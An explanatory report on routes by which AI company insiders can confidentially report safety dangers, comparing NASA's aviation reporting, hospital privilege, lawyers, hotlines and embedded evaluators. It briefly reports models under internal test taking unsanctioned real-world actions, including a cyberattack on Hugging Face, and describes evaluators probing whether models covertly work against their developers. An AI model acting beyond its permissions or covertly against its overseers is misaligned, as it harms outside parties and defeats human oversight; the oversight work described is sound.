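# How confidential AI safety reports can reach regulators and boards

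## What it takes for a worker's concern to reach someone who can act

A confidential AI safety report is information about a possible danger or breach that someone who works with an AI system (the reporter) gives to a person or body able to examine it or pass it on. The recipient promises not to reveal the source. The reporter may be an employee, a contractor or an outside tester. To have any effect, the report has to reach someone who can act on the danger, usually a competent authority or the board of the company concerned. A competent authority is a public body with the legal remit to receive the report and the power to act on it. The report may go through an intermediary, such as a hotline, a lawyer or a nonprofit. Some reporters withhold their names even from the recipient, which makes their reports anonymous rather than confidential.

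Aviation, nuclear power and finance have had systems for confidential reports for years. In AI the question is recent and mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their staff already talk about danger in public. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for tools to slow automated AI development. That September, an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about the race to superintelligence, and two serving colleagues backed parts of it under their own names (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). These statements express general judgments about where the technology is heading, whereas a confidential report usually contains a fact about one model, test or decision that the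 company treats as secret and few people know.

### Dangers that only staff can see

By the time the public can use a new model, its developer has trained it, tested it, perhaps used it inside the company, and decided that it is fit for release. Outsiders see the product and whatever documents the developer publishes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, lists safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where outsiders lack information.

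Some hidden problems are mundane. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he described a frontier developer that had no working monitoring for three to four weeks after a major release. Users would have had no way to notice. In April 2025, insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* includes the OpenAI case. AIWI compiled that collection from public sources and did not check it with the companies.

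People outside a company can discover an incident without an insider's help if it affects outside systems. Nolan reported that models under internal test at Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face, which the victim could notice. If a model had done the same thing on its developer's own machines, only employees would have been in a position to see it.

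An insider may have clear evidence of a danger that breaks no law. Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that whistleblower statutes in the United States often protect only reports of violations, and that no law covers many AI dangers. Only a few states also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health and safety". Ganz and Koch argue that this gap matters more in AI than elsewhere because the technology moves fast and few people outside the companies understand it. They add that whistleblowers in other industries expose 40% of fraud, while internal audits expose 16.5%. These figures may not apply to a danger that has yet to harm anyone, because fraud leaves behind records and victims.

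From here on, this report uses an invented example. An engineer at a frontier developer belongs to a team of five that runs dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could give real help with, say, a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks. The engineer learns that somebody changed the result of one such test before the company released the model, but doesn't know who did it or why. The change may have hidden a danger from the people who approved the release, or it may have corrected a faulty measurement. Nobody outside the company has reason to suspect either, and only a few colleagues were well placed to notice.

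### From exit agreements to a hotline proposal

Staff at AI companies first jointly pressed the question of how to get concerns to people who can act in 2024, after a dispute about exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, left that spring and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, putting at risk equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the agreements also barred departing staff from mentioning that the agreements existed, so outsiders learned their scope only after Kokotajlo spoke and Vox investigated. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and promised to remove the clauses from its standard exit papers.

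On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them unnamed, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not ...". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. They also asked for a verifiably anonymous process through which staff could raise concerns with the company's board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. They did not spell out who would check a concern before it reached these recipients, or what would oblige anyone to respond.

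Legislators first took up protecting workers from retaliation for reporting a concern, which is a separate matter from how the report reaches someone who can act. California passed a law in 2025 that covers some AI whistleblowers. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, it would protect workers who report a serious danger even if they cannot point to a broken law.

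William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer who signed the letter, wanted something more modest, a neutral expert to consult before deciding whether a concern deserved a report. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, had faced that decision as an outside tester of GPT-4. He thought the testing project was inadequate and the early safety measures were ineffective, so he asked friends in the AI safety community for advice and then went to OpenAI's board. By his account, OpenAI dismissed him from the testing programme for doing so.

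In September 2024, legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed in *MIT Technology Review* an AI safety hotline where employees could discuss a concern with someone qualified to judge it. AIWI's Third Opinion service now offers a similar consultation. Frazier did not specify in his proposal how an urgent report, once experts had verified it, would get from the hotline to an authority.

### The stages of the route

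A report that leads to a change passes through most or all of seven stages. The table defines each stage and shows how it would apply to the altered test if the engineer used a hotline.

| Stage | What happens | The altered test |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A person gives information about a possible danger or breach to someone able to examine it or pass it on. | The engineer tells the hotline about the changed result. |
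| Triage | The recipient sorts the report by how serious, urgent and credible it looks, before investigating it. | Hotline staff ask what the test measured and whether the public can already use the model. |
| Verification | Someone checks whether the content of the report is true, to a stated standard. | An expert compares the original test log with the figure in the release documents. |
| Decision to escalate | Someone decides whether the report, or what the check established, should go to a person or body with more power to act. | The hotline weighs the danger against the risk of exposing the engineer. |
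| Transmission | The holder of the report conveys it to that person or body. | A regulator receives a summary that leaves out how the change came to light. |
| Action | The recipient uses its powers to look into the danger or reduce it. | The regulator demands the company's test records for the model. |
| Feedback | The reporter learns that the report arrived and what came of it. | The engineer hears that an inquiry has begun. |

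The order of these stages can vary. A reporter may go straight to a regulator, which then handles every stage itself, and a very urgent report may move on before anyone has finished checking it. It is still useful to distinguish the stages, because triage and verification take technical knowledge, while action takes legal power. A hotline staffed by experts may have no authority over a developer, and a prosecutor's office may have nobody who can read a test log. Ganz and Koch say that agencies receiving AI reports need access to technical expertise, and that a law protecting reporters needs an agency able to act on what they report.

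The stages also conflict with each other. A report is faster to verify when it includes details such as the test involved, the original figure and the day the figure changed. But in a team of five, those details could let the company identify the engineer once they appear in a regulator's letter.

Feedback comes last, but it affects whether anyone reports again. Ganz and Koch write that without deadlines for a response, potential whistleblowers tend to believe that nothing will happen, and that this belief is the primary deterrent. They point to the European Union's whistleblowing directive, which requires recipients to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. When the European AI Office opened a channel for AI reports in November 2025, it committed to confirming receipt and reporting back on a similar timetable, according to AIWI's *EU AI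 Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). To give feedback to an anonymous reporter, a recipient also needs a way to reply without knowing who the person is.

### Who reports, and what happens to them

Confidential reports that work as intended leave little public trace, so the people who make them are hard to study. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) tried to inform policymakers who might design such an office. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and by the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower organisation. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. Where information was missing, they gave a range, counting every unknown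 as a no for the lower end and as a yes for the upper end.

At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to act at least partly on moral grounds. Motives were often mixed, as at least a third seemed to bear a grudge and 27% had some prospect of financial gain. At least 90% worked for the organisation they reported. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most commonly harassment or unjust dismissal, and four received death threats. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% had gone outside by their last report. Only four (13%) sought anonymity. All four had it for a time, but two later lost it.

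Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favours famous cases, and contains only people who managed to get a report through. These weaknesses affect some results more than others. The 13% figure is almost no guide to reporters in general, since a person who stays anonymous is less likely to end up on a list of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker themselves attribute it mainly to sampling and to the stress that clouds reporters' decisions. The retaliation rate may also be too high, because a public fight with an employer is part of what makes a case notable. The findings on the move from internal to external reporting and on moral motives seem more reliable. Earlier research without the bias towards famous cases also found the move from internal to external reporting. Moral motives also ranked first in a 2010 study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, even though they stood to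 receive a share of any money the government recovered.

How often people report internally first is less clear. Three quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisations, according to AIWI's *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* (2025), against half in Beri and Baker's sample. Either way, an authority will often receive a report about something the employer has already heard from the same person. If the engineer asks a manager about the changed result in March and a regulator asks the company about it in May, the manager will quickly guess who reported it.

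Beri and Baker found three deterrents to reporting in many of the cases: social consequences (47–77%), fear of retaliation (43–83%) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (40–83%). These ranges suggest that doubt about action is comparable to fear of retaliation as a deterrent, but they overlap too much to support Ganz and Koch's view that it is the main one. A law against retaliation does nothing to remove this doubt.

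None of those cases is later than 2020. AIWI has collected 22 cases from AI and large technology companies, six with named whistleblowers and sixteen in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. All six named people tried internal channels first. Anonymity is far more common in this collection than among Beri and Baker's 30 cases, but this too results from how the cases were selected. AIWI worked from public sources, so its collection misses any report that a board or regulator dealt with quietly.

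AIWI also surveyed insiders at frontier developers in 2025. Koch said on The Cognitive Revolution that AIWI shared a separate link for each company through its own network and directly with individuals, then added a public call, and collected no names or contact details. Koch gave early percentages while the survey was still open but did not say how many people had answered, so a figure such as 55% could be based on twenty people or two hundred.

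About half the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk. None were confident that government would understand a concern or act on it, and one would not have tried to report one without knowing the right person or agency to contact. About 55% were unaware of the internal whistleblowing policy that their company claims to have. More than 90% knew of no organisation that supports whistleblowers.

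The survey results that Koch reported predate the European AI Office's channel. They may also exaggerate the distrust of government, because people who answer a whistleblower group's survey probably worry more than their colleagues do. The same bias makes the last figure more striking, since people AIWI could reach through its own network ought to know more about such organisations than most. If half of insiders doubt their own judgment of a risk, Saunders's wish for someone to consult was common, and the engineer with the altered test, who cannot tell a cover-up from a correction, would share it.

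Koch estimated that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems. AIWI has since developed another survey with Coventry University, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents do not have to name their employer, so AIWI screens for impostors by controlling how people reach the survey, asking about trivial details that only staff would know, and monitoring metadata on how respondents complete it. That last check is hard to reconcile with the promise, on the same page, of "no metadata collection". A hotline for AI safety reports faces the same difficulty with more at stake, because its staff must check that an unnamed caller works at the company in question without learning enough to identify the caller.

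## Confidential, anonymous and legally privileged reports

The recipient knows who made a confidential report but not who made an anonymous one. A report is privileged if the law prevents courts or agencies from demanding its content or using it as evidence. Privilege applies to the content, not the reporter's name, so a report can be both confidential and privileged.

| Question | Confidential | Anonymous | Privileged |
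|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the name? | The recipient | Only the reporter | Usually the recipient |
| Whom can a court compel to reveal it? | The recipient, unless a law protects the name | Nobody, if the recipient holds no trace of the sender | Nobody, if the privilege covers the name and no exception applies |
| Can anyone use the content against a person or company? | Yes, unless an authority has agreed not to | Yes | Not in the proceedings that the privilege covers |

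Limited immunity is a separate protection that applies to the person making the report. An authority promises not to punish the reporter for a breach connected with the report if the reporter meets certain conditions.

Each kind of report has a drawback. If the engineer with the altered test reports anonymously, an expert who finds two versions of the test log may have no way to ask which is the original. If the report is confidential, the expert can ask, but the engineer has to trust the hotline's staff to be discreet, keep their computers secure and resist demands for the engineer's name. Legal privilege would let the engineer write frankly about the whole team's mistakes, but a regulator might then be unable to obtain the report or rely on it.

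### How NASA handles aviation reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

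The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975. By August it had agreed that NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, would receive and analyse the reports. The FAA recognised that its power to fine pilots and suspend their certificates "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program" (quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA). NASA had no part in enforcement. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding. NASA bars the system's analysts from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

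Anyone involved in aviation can file an ASRS report on paper or online. Airlines also forward copies of reports that staff have made to the airline's own safety programme. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, gives a yearly total of about 126,000 ASRS reports, including about 107,100 that came through airlines. The employer already has those reports when NASA receives them, so NASA's confidentiality mainly protects the reporter from the regulator.

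The top part of the form is a detachable identity strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They sort it by type, decide how much further work it needs and look for urgent hazards. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. They choose some reports for detailed study and may telephone the reporter to clear up a point.

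The analysts then remove everything that could identify the people involved. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. Once the coded record has passed its final checks and entered a public database, NASA destroys the original report. A report is therefore confidential when it arrives and anonymous in NASA's files by the end. Analysts can call the reporter back because the report isn't anonymous from the start. In a 2021 circular, the FAA stated that no breach of confidentiality had occurred under NASA's management.

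NASA can send warnings about urgent hazards before adding the reports to the database. If a report describes something like a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, NASA removes identifying details and sends an alert message to whoever has the authority to correct the problem, such as the FAA or an airport. It uses an Alert Bulletin for time-critical hazards and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones. NASA also discusses selected alerts with the FAA and others in a monthly teleconference, but it cannot order anyone to act. After one notice in 2023, an FAA office confirmed that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and said that it expected to correct them by October. The office could confirm the error by comparing the charts, without knowing who had noticed it.

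NASA received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts in June 2026 (NASA, 2026). Airline and air taxi pilots filed nearly half of the reports. Since 1976, NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. NASA does not check whether the reports are true. It learns from their number and detail, and leaves the recipient of an alert to establish the facts.

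These figures measure activity, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The system's influence on particular rules is easier to trace. NASA says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars flight crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight.

### Limited immunity and its exceptions

Pilots who report to NASA have two protections against the FAA. One is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25 (reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED*), which prohibits the FAA from using a report to NASA, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, unless the information concerns an accident or a crime.

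The FAA may still learn of the same violation in another way, for example from an air traffic controller. The other protection covers that case, and its terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also known as Advisory Circular 00-46F. The FAA may then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine and suspends no certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
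- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned identity strip is that proof. A pilot who wants the waiver has to show the strip to the FAA and so give up secrecy, but NASA never makes that choice for the pilot. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, pilots often file to obtain the waiver. The number of reports therefore partly reflects this incentive, not just trust in NASA's discretion.

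NASA does not remove the reporter's name from reports of crimes or accidents. If the first reading turns up a crime, NASA refers the report to the Department of Justice and the FAA. It sends accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Someone who reports an accident, wrongly thinking it too minor to count as one, can therefore lose confidentiality as well as immunity. NASA tells people not to send it reports of crimes or accidents.

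The FAA has kept extending this kind of protection. In October 2026, it issued an order that shields certain safety information shared by industry groups, again to encourage voluntary reporting (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

### Patient safety organisations

American hospitals have a reporting system that relies on legal privilege. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital or other healthcare provider can send its analyses of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation. These organisations can be public or private, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists them. They pool material from several providers, look for patterns and send back advice. Congress wanted to remove the fear of lawsuits that discouraged providers from sharing their mistakes, without hiding records that patients and regulators could already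 obtain.

The Act protects "patient safety work product". The U.S. Code defines this to include material that a provider prepares for a patient safety organisation and reports to it, material that the organisation develops itself, and anything that would reveal the deliberations or the fact that someone reported. Medical records, bills and other original records do not qualify, even if someone sends a copy to a patient safety organisation.

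Under the U.S. Code, nobody can obtain the privileged material by subpoena, pre-trial discovery or freedom of information request. Courts, agencies and state professional disciplinary bodies cannot admit it as evidence. A separate duty of confidentiality forbids disclosure, and HHS can impose a penalty of up to $14,960 for each violation, under the scale it set in October 2023. Providers may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith, whether directly to a patient safety organisation or through the provider.

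Three exceptions lift both the privilege and the duty of confidentiality:

- A criminal court may use the material if a judge has examined it in private and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.
- An employee who sues over retaliation may use what the claim requires.
- Anyone may disclose the material if every provider it identifies agrees.

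Holders may also share material that identifies nobody. Other exceptions allow disclosure to particular recipients without ending the privilege. These recipients include approved researchers, the Food and Drug Administration (for products it regulates), a body that accredits the provider, and the police, if the person disclosing the material reasonably believes the police need it to deal with a crime. No general exception allows a state health inspector to see a hospital's analysis of a death.

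In its guidance *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), HHS told regulators that they should not demand protected material, and told providers that they could not use such material to meet their legal reporting duties, which they must satisfy from other records. Some providers had apparently been avoiding these duties, either by keeping legally required records only inside the protected system and refusing to hand them over, or by putting a copy into the system, destroying the original and claiming that the copy was privileged. HHS answered that a record the law requires a provider to keep is an original record wherever the provider stores it, and that if the original disappears, the last copy loses its protection.

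A regulator can still obtain the underlying facts lawfully. Witnesses may describe what they saw. A provider may repeat an analysis using unprotected records, or withdraw information from the protected system before reporting it to the patient safety organisation. All these routes depend on the regulator knowing what to ask for.

The results have been mixed. In 2019 the department's inspector general, HHS OIG, found that over half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those said that its feedback had helped to prevent harm, though they were judging a service they had chosen to use. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme had fallen short nationally, partly because uncertainty about the legal protections made some hospitals reluctant to share data. By March 2026 officials had carried out the inspector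 general's recommendation to clarify the limits on how a national database may use the material, according to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program*. The privilege had by then kept some material from regulators for two decades, and some hospitals still did not trust it enough to be candid.

The aviation and hospital systems also protect different parties. NASA's rules mostly protect an individual from a regulator. The hospital privilege protects the reporting employee too, but it mainly protects the institution, which may itself be at fault.

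### An inbox, a lawyer and a court order

Some hotlines offer a two-way anonymous inbox. The reporter gets a case number and a password, and can log in later to answer the recipient's questions without giving a name. The recipient can therefore follow up but still cannot connect the report with a person, so it remains anonymous. However, the reporter has to keep checking the inbox, and each answer may contain a detail that narrows down who is writing. If the server records internet addresses, a court could demand them from the operator, which makes the report closer to a confidential one even if the website calls it anonymous. Like NASA's identity strip, the password can also help a reporter who later needs to prove having made the report, perhaps in a retaliation claim, since the reporter can do so by logging in.

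Suppose the engineer goes to a lawyer, who writes to a regulator about the altered test without naming the client. The lawyer knows the engineer's name and keeps it confidential, while the regulator receives an anonymous report. Privilege covers what the engineer told the lawyer in order to get legal advice. It does not cover the letter, which the lawyer sent to an outsider, or the test log, which does not become privileged because the engineer described it to a lawyer. The engineer's name may not be privileged either, because American courts do not usually protect a client's identity, although they make exceptions where naming the client would reveal what the client said in confidence. The engineer should ask the lawyer about this before the letter goes out.

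Suppose a company persuades a court to order the recipient to name the reporter. A hotline that had only promised confidentiality would have to comply or risk punishment for contempt. NASA would no longer have the name if it had already returned the strip and destroyed the original. Before then, it might have to comply. In its 2025 filing, the agency bases its assurance of confidentiality on the FAA's circular, on 14 CFR 91.25 and on two exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA states in the circular that its contents do not have the force of law. The regulation restricts only the FAA, and the exemptions deal with requests from the public. None of these clearly entitles NASA to refuse a court order.

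A patient safety organisation could refuse an order to disclose a reporter's name even while it still held the name, because its privilege covers material that identifies an employee who reported, with exceptions for crimes and retaliation claims. An honest promise to a reporter would therefore include how long the recipient keeps the name and which law, if any, would let it refuse such an order.

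### What carries over to AI

NASA's method would suit AI hazards that recur across companies. Several developers might use the same faulty test software, or lose their monitoring after a release, as happened for weeks at the company Koch described. An independent body could remove the names and send every developer the kind of warning that nobody could give the pilots of Flight 514. NASA already runs a similar system for American railways, and it lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the fields that have developed their own versions.

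The altered test is a harder case because it concerns one decision at one company. In a presentation on cybersecurity, NASA (2021) said it removes details that identify companies as well as people. With those details removed, a regulator would learn only that some developer had changed the result of some test, and would have nothing to investigate. If the notice named the company and the test, suspicion would fall on a team of five. The regulator also could not check the facts as easily as the FAA office that compared its own charts, because the evidence is in the company's files.

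NASA usually gets more than 10,000 reports a month, so it can learn from them without verifying any. A recipient of AI reports could not rely on volume in this way. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people in the world are in a position to see the most serious problems in AI, so the recipient may get a single report of a grave danger and have to find out whether it is true. That could take months of questioning the reporter. If the recipient kept the reporter's name no longer than NASA does, it would need another way to stay in touch, such as a two-way inbox.

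The FAA's immunity works because the FAA would otherwise impose the penalty. The engineer has more to fear from an employer, who could dismiss the engineer or sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. A regulator cannot waive the employer's claims through its own policy; that requires a statute. Immunity from the regulator could still help the colleague who changed the result, if the change was an honest mistake and the colleague wanted to admit it.

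NASA's exception for crimes would be a poor model for AI. If someone had falsified the test result to deceive an authority, a system with the same rule would send the engineer's report to prosecutors with the engineer's name on it. The rule makes some sense in aviation, where the reporter is often the person who broke the rules, but in AI the reporter will more often be a witness. A system for AI could deny immunity to wrongdoers and still keep a witness's name secret, with separate, narrow rules for any disclosure against the witness's wishes.

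A legal privilege for developers' own reviews of safety incidents might lead engineers to write more openly about what went wrong, since courts could not read the reviews. Hospitals have a similar privilege, but the law also requires them to keep medical records and many other documents, so an inspector who cannot see the analysis can still read the patient's chart. Before giving AI companies this privilege, a legislature would have to make them keep original test results, with a history of every change, where a regulator could get them. Otherwise a developer could put the only copy of the altered test into a privileged review, much as some healthcare providers did with records they were supposed to produce.

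## Hotlines, lawyers and outside evaluators as go-betweens

The engineer with the altered test does not yet know whether there is anything to report, and someone outside the chain of command could help settle that. An intermediary can explain the law, judge a technical question, and submit a report in its own name to an authority. It is also less daunting than the state, and people who distrust an agency may still talk to a lawyer or a respected researcher.

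An intermediary cannot order a developer to hand over its test records. Confiding in one may also leave a person without legal protection, because many whistleblower laws cover only reports to particular recipients. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns insiders about one example, *Digital Realty* (2018), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The employee in that case had told only managers, but the Act would not protect someone who had told only a hotline either. California's AI whistleblower law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to an outside hotline.

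The table compares four kinds of intermediary, mainly under American law.

| Question | Ombudsperson | Lawyer | Nonprofit service | Evaluator inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The employer | The client, a share of an award, or a charity | Mostly donors | It varies; some take no fee from the company |
| Who can compel its records? | Often a court | Almost nobody, where privilege applies | A court, unless its lawyers are advising the caller | A court; the company may also own the computers |
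| Is telling it a protected disclosure? | Uncertain | Partly, under trade-secret law | Usually not | Usually not |
| May it contact an authority itself? | Only in an emergency | With the client's consent | Yes, but a careful service asks the caller first | The contract and general law decide |

### Ombudspersons

An organisational ombudsperson is a neutral listener whom a company, university or agency employs outside its normal management. Staff can describe a problem to the ombudsperson without starting an official process, but the ombudsperson has no power to investigate formally or make decisions. The ombudsperson might help the engineer think through the options, carry a message to a manager with the engineer's permission, or suggest to the company's leaders that every change to a test result require a second signature.

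Under the standards of the International Ombuds Association, the main professional body, telling an ombudsperson does not count as notifying the organisation. This rule makes confidentiality possible. If the law treated the organisation as knowing whatever the ombudsperson heard, the organisation would have to act on it and would want to hear all of it.

The rule can also hurt the person who speaks. Suppose the engineer talks to an ombudsperson in March, and in June someone uses the model to attack a hospital's network. The company can truthfully say that nobody notified it in March. If it dismissed the engineer in April, the engineer would struggle to win a retaliation claim, which normally requires proof that the employer knew about the report. Anyone who wants to put the company on notice also has to use a formal channel.

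The association's standards require ombudspersons to keep what they hear secret unless someone faces an imminent risk of serious harm. American courts do not have to protect this confidentiality. In 1991 a federal trial court in Missouri let the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas keep conversations with its ombuds office out of a lawsuit. Six years later, the federal appeals court for the region refused to recognise a privilege for ombuds conversations in another case against the same company.

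### Lawyers

AIWI recommends that insiders see an independent lawyer before they escalate a high-stakes concern, even inside the company. A lawyer can work out which protections apply, explain how to document the problem lawfully, and prepare the client for retaliation. The company's own lawyers cannot do this because they act for the company. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally brought over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure does not by itself show that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones, because so many whistleblowers try internal channels first that they would bring a large share of the cases either way.

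American trade-secret law protects disclosures to lawyers more than disclosures to any other intermediary. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official is immune from trade-secret claims if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act does not mention hotlines, technical experts or evaluators, and it does little for someone whose concern involves no suspected violation. The engineer could ask the lawyer whether the altered test might break a law, for example because the company published the changed figure.

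The lawyer may approach an authority if the client agrees, and can leave out the client's name. But few lawyers can interpret a test log. Paying a lawyer is also difficult. Lawyers who represent whistleblowers often work for a share of the award that an agency such as the SEC pays for a successful tip. Reporting a danger that breaks no law earns no award, so the client would have to pay or find a lawyer willing to work for free.

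### Nonprofit services

Several nonprofits try to fill these gaps. AIWI, hosted by the German whistleblower association Whistleblower-Netzwerk, refers insiders to pro bono lawyers and offers grants towards legal defence costs. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously question independent experts, whom the insider and AIWI choose together. AIWI designed the service for questions that reveal no confidential information.

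Psst, an American nonprofit for technology workers, offers an encrypted online safe where people can leave information they are not ready to report, and its lawyers can look for others with the same concern. The Signals Network helps whistleblowers with legal, psychological and safety needs, and has worked with journalists. These services overlap, but an engineer who wants to know whether a changed result is suspicious needs Third Opinion more than the other two.

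A nonprofit may contact a regulator, but the regulator has no more duty to respond to it than to any other member of the public. People who talk to a nonprofit have little protection in Europe too. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) tells European staff that taking concerns to civil society organisations may count as public disclosure. The law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or an authority's failure to act. Someone who asks a general question without disclosing anything avoids this problem.

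Companies may also resist. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for developers to publish details of their whistleblowing systems, Koch told Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* without naming the company. A company would have more reason to go to court if it learned that a nonprofit held details of its unreleased models.

### Evaluators working inside the companies

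In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed with a similar promise on 12 September. The evaluators' main job is to test a company's claims about its models. Because they understand the work and sit close to the people who do it, employees might think of bringing concerns to them.

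Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving this access. Anthropic supplies the six METR staff with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

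These redactions can be large. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

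On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details of the agreements differ (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026; Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*; Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

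| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms of particular interest |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; a second study of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. |
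| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings. |

The evaluators also differ in their funding and independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, provides devices and a workspace, and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

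These arrangements are poor channels for confidential reports. Apollo's team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without OpenAI's advance approval, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer at OpenAI who took the altered test to Apollo could therefore be exposed before describing it. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the approved list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an employee who wants to make contact quietly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

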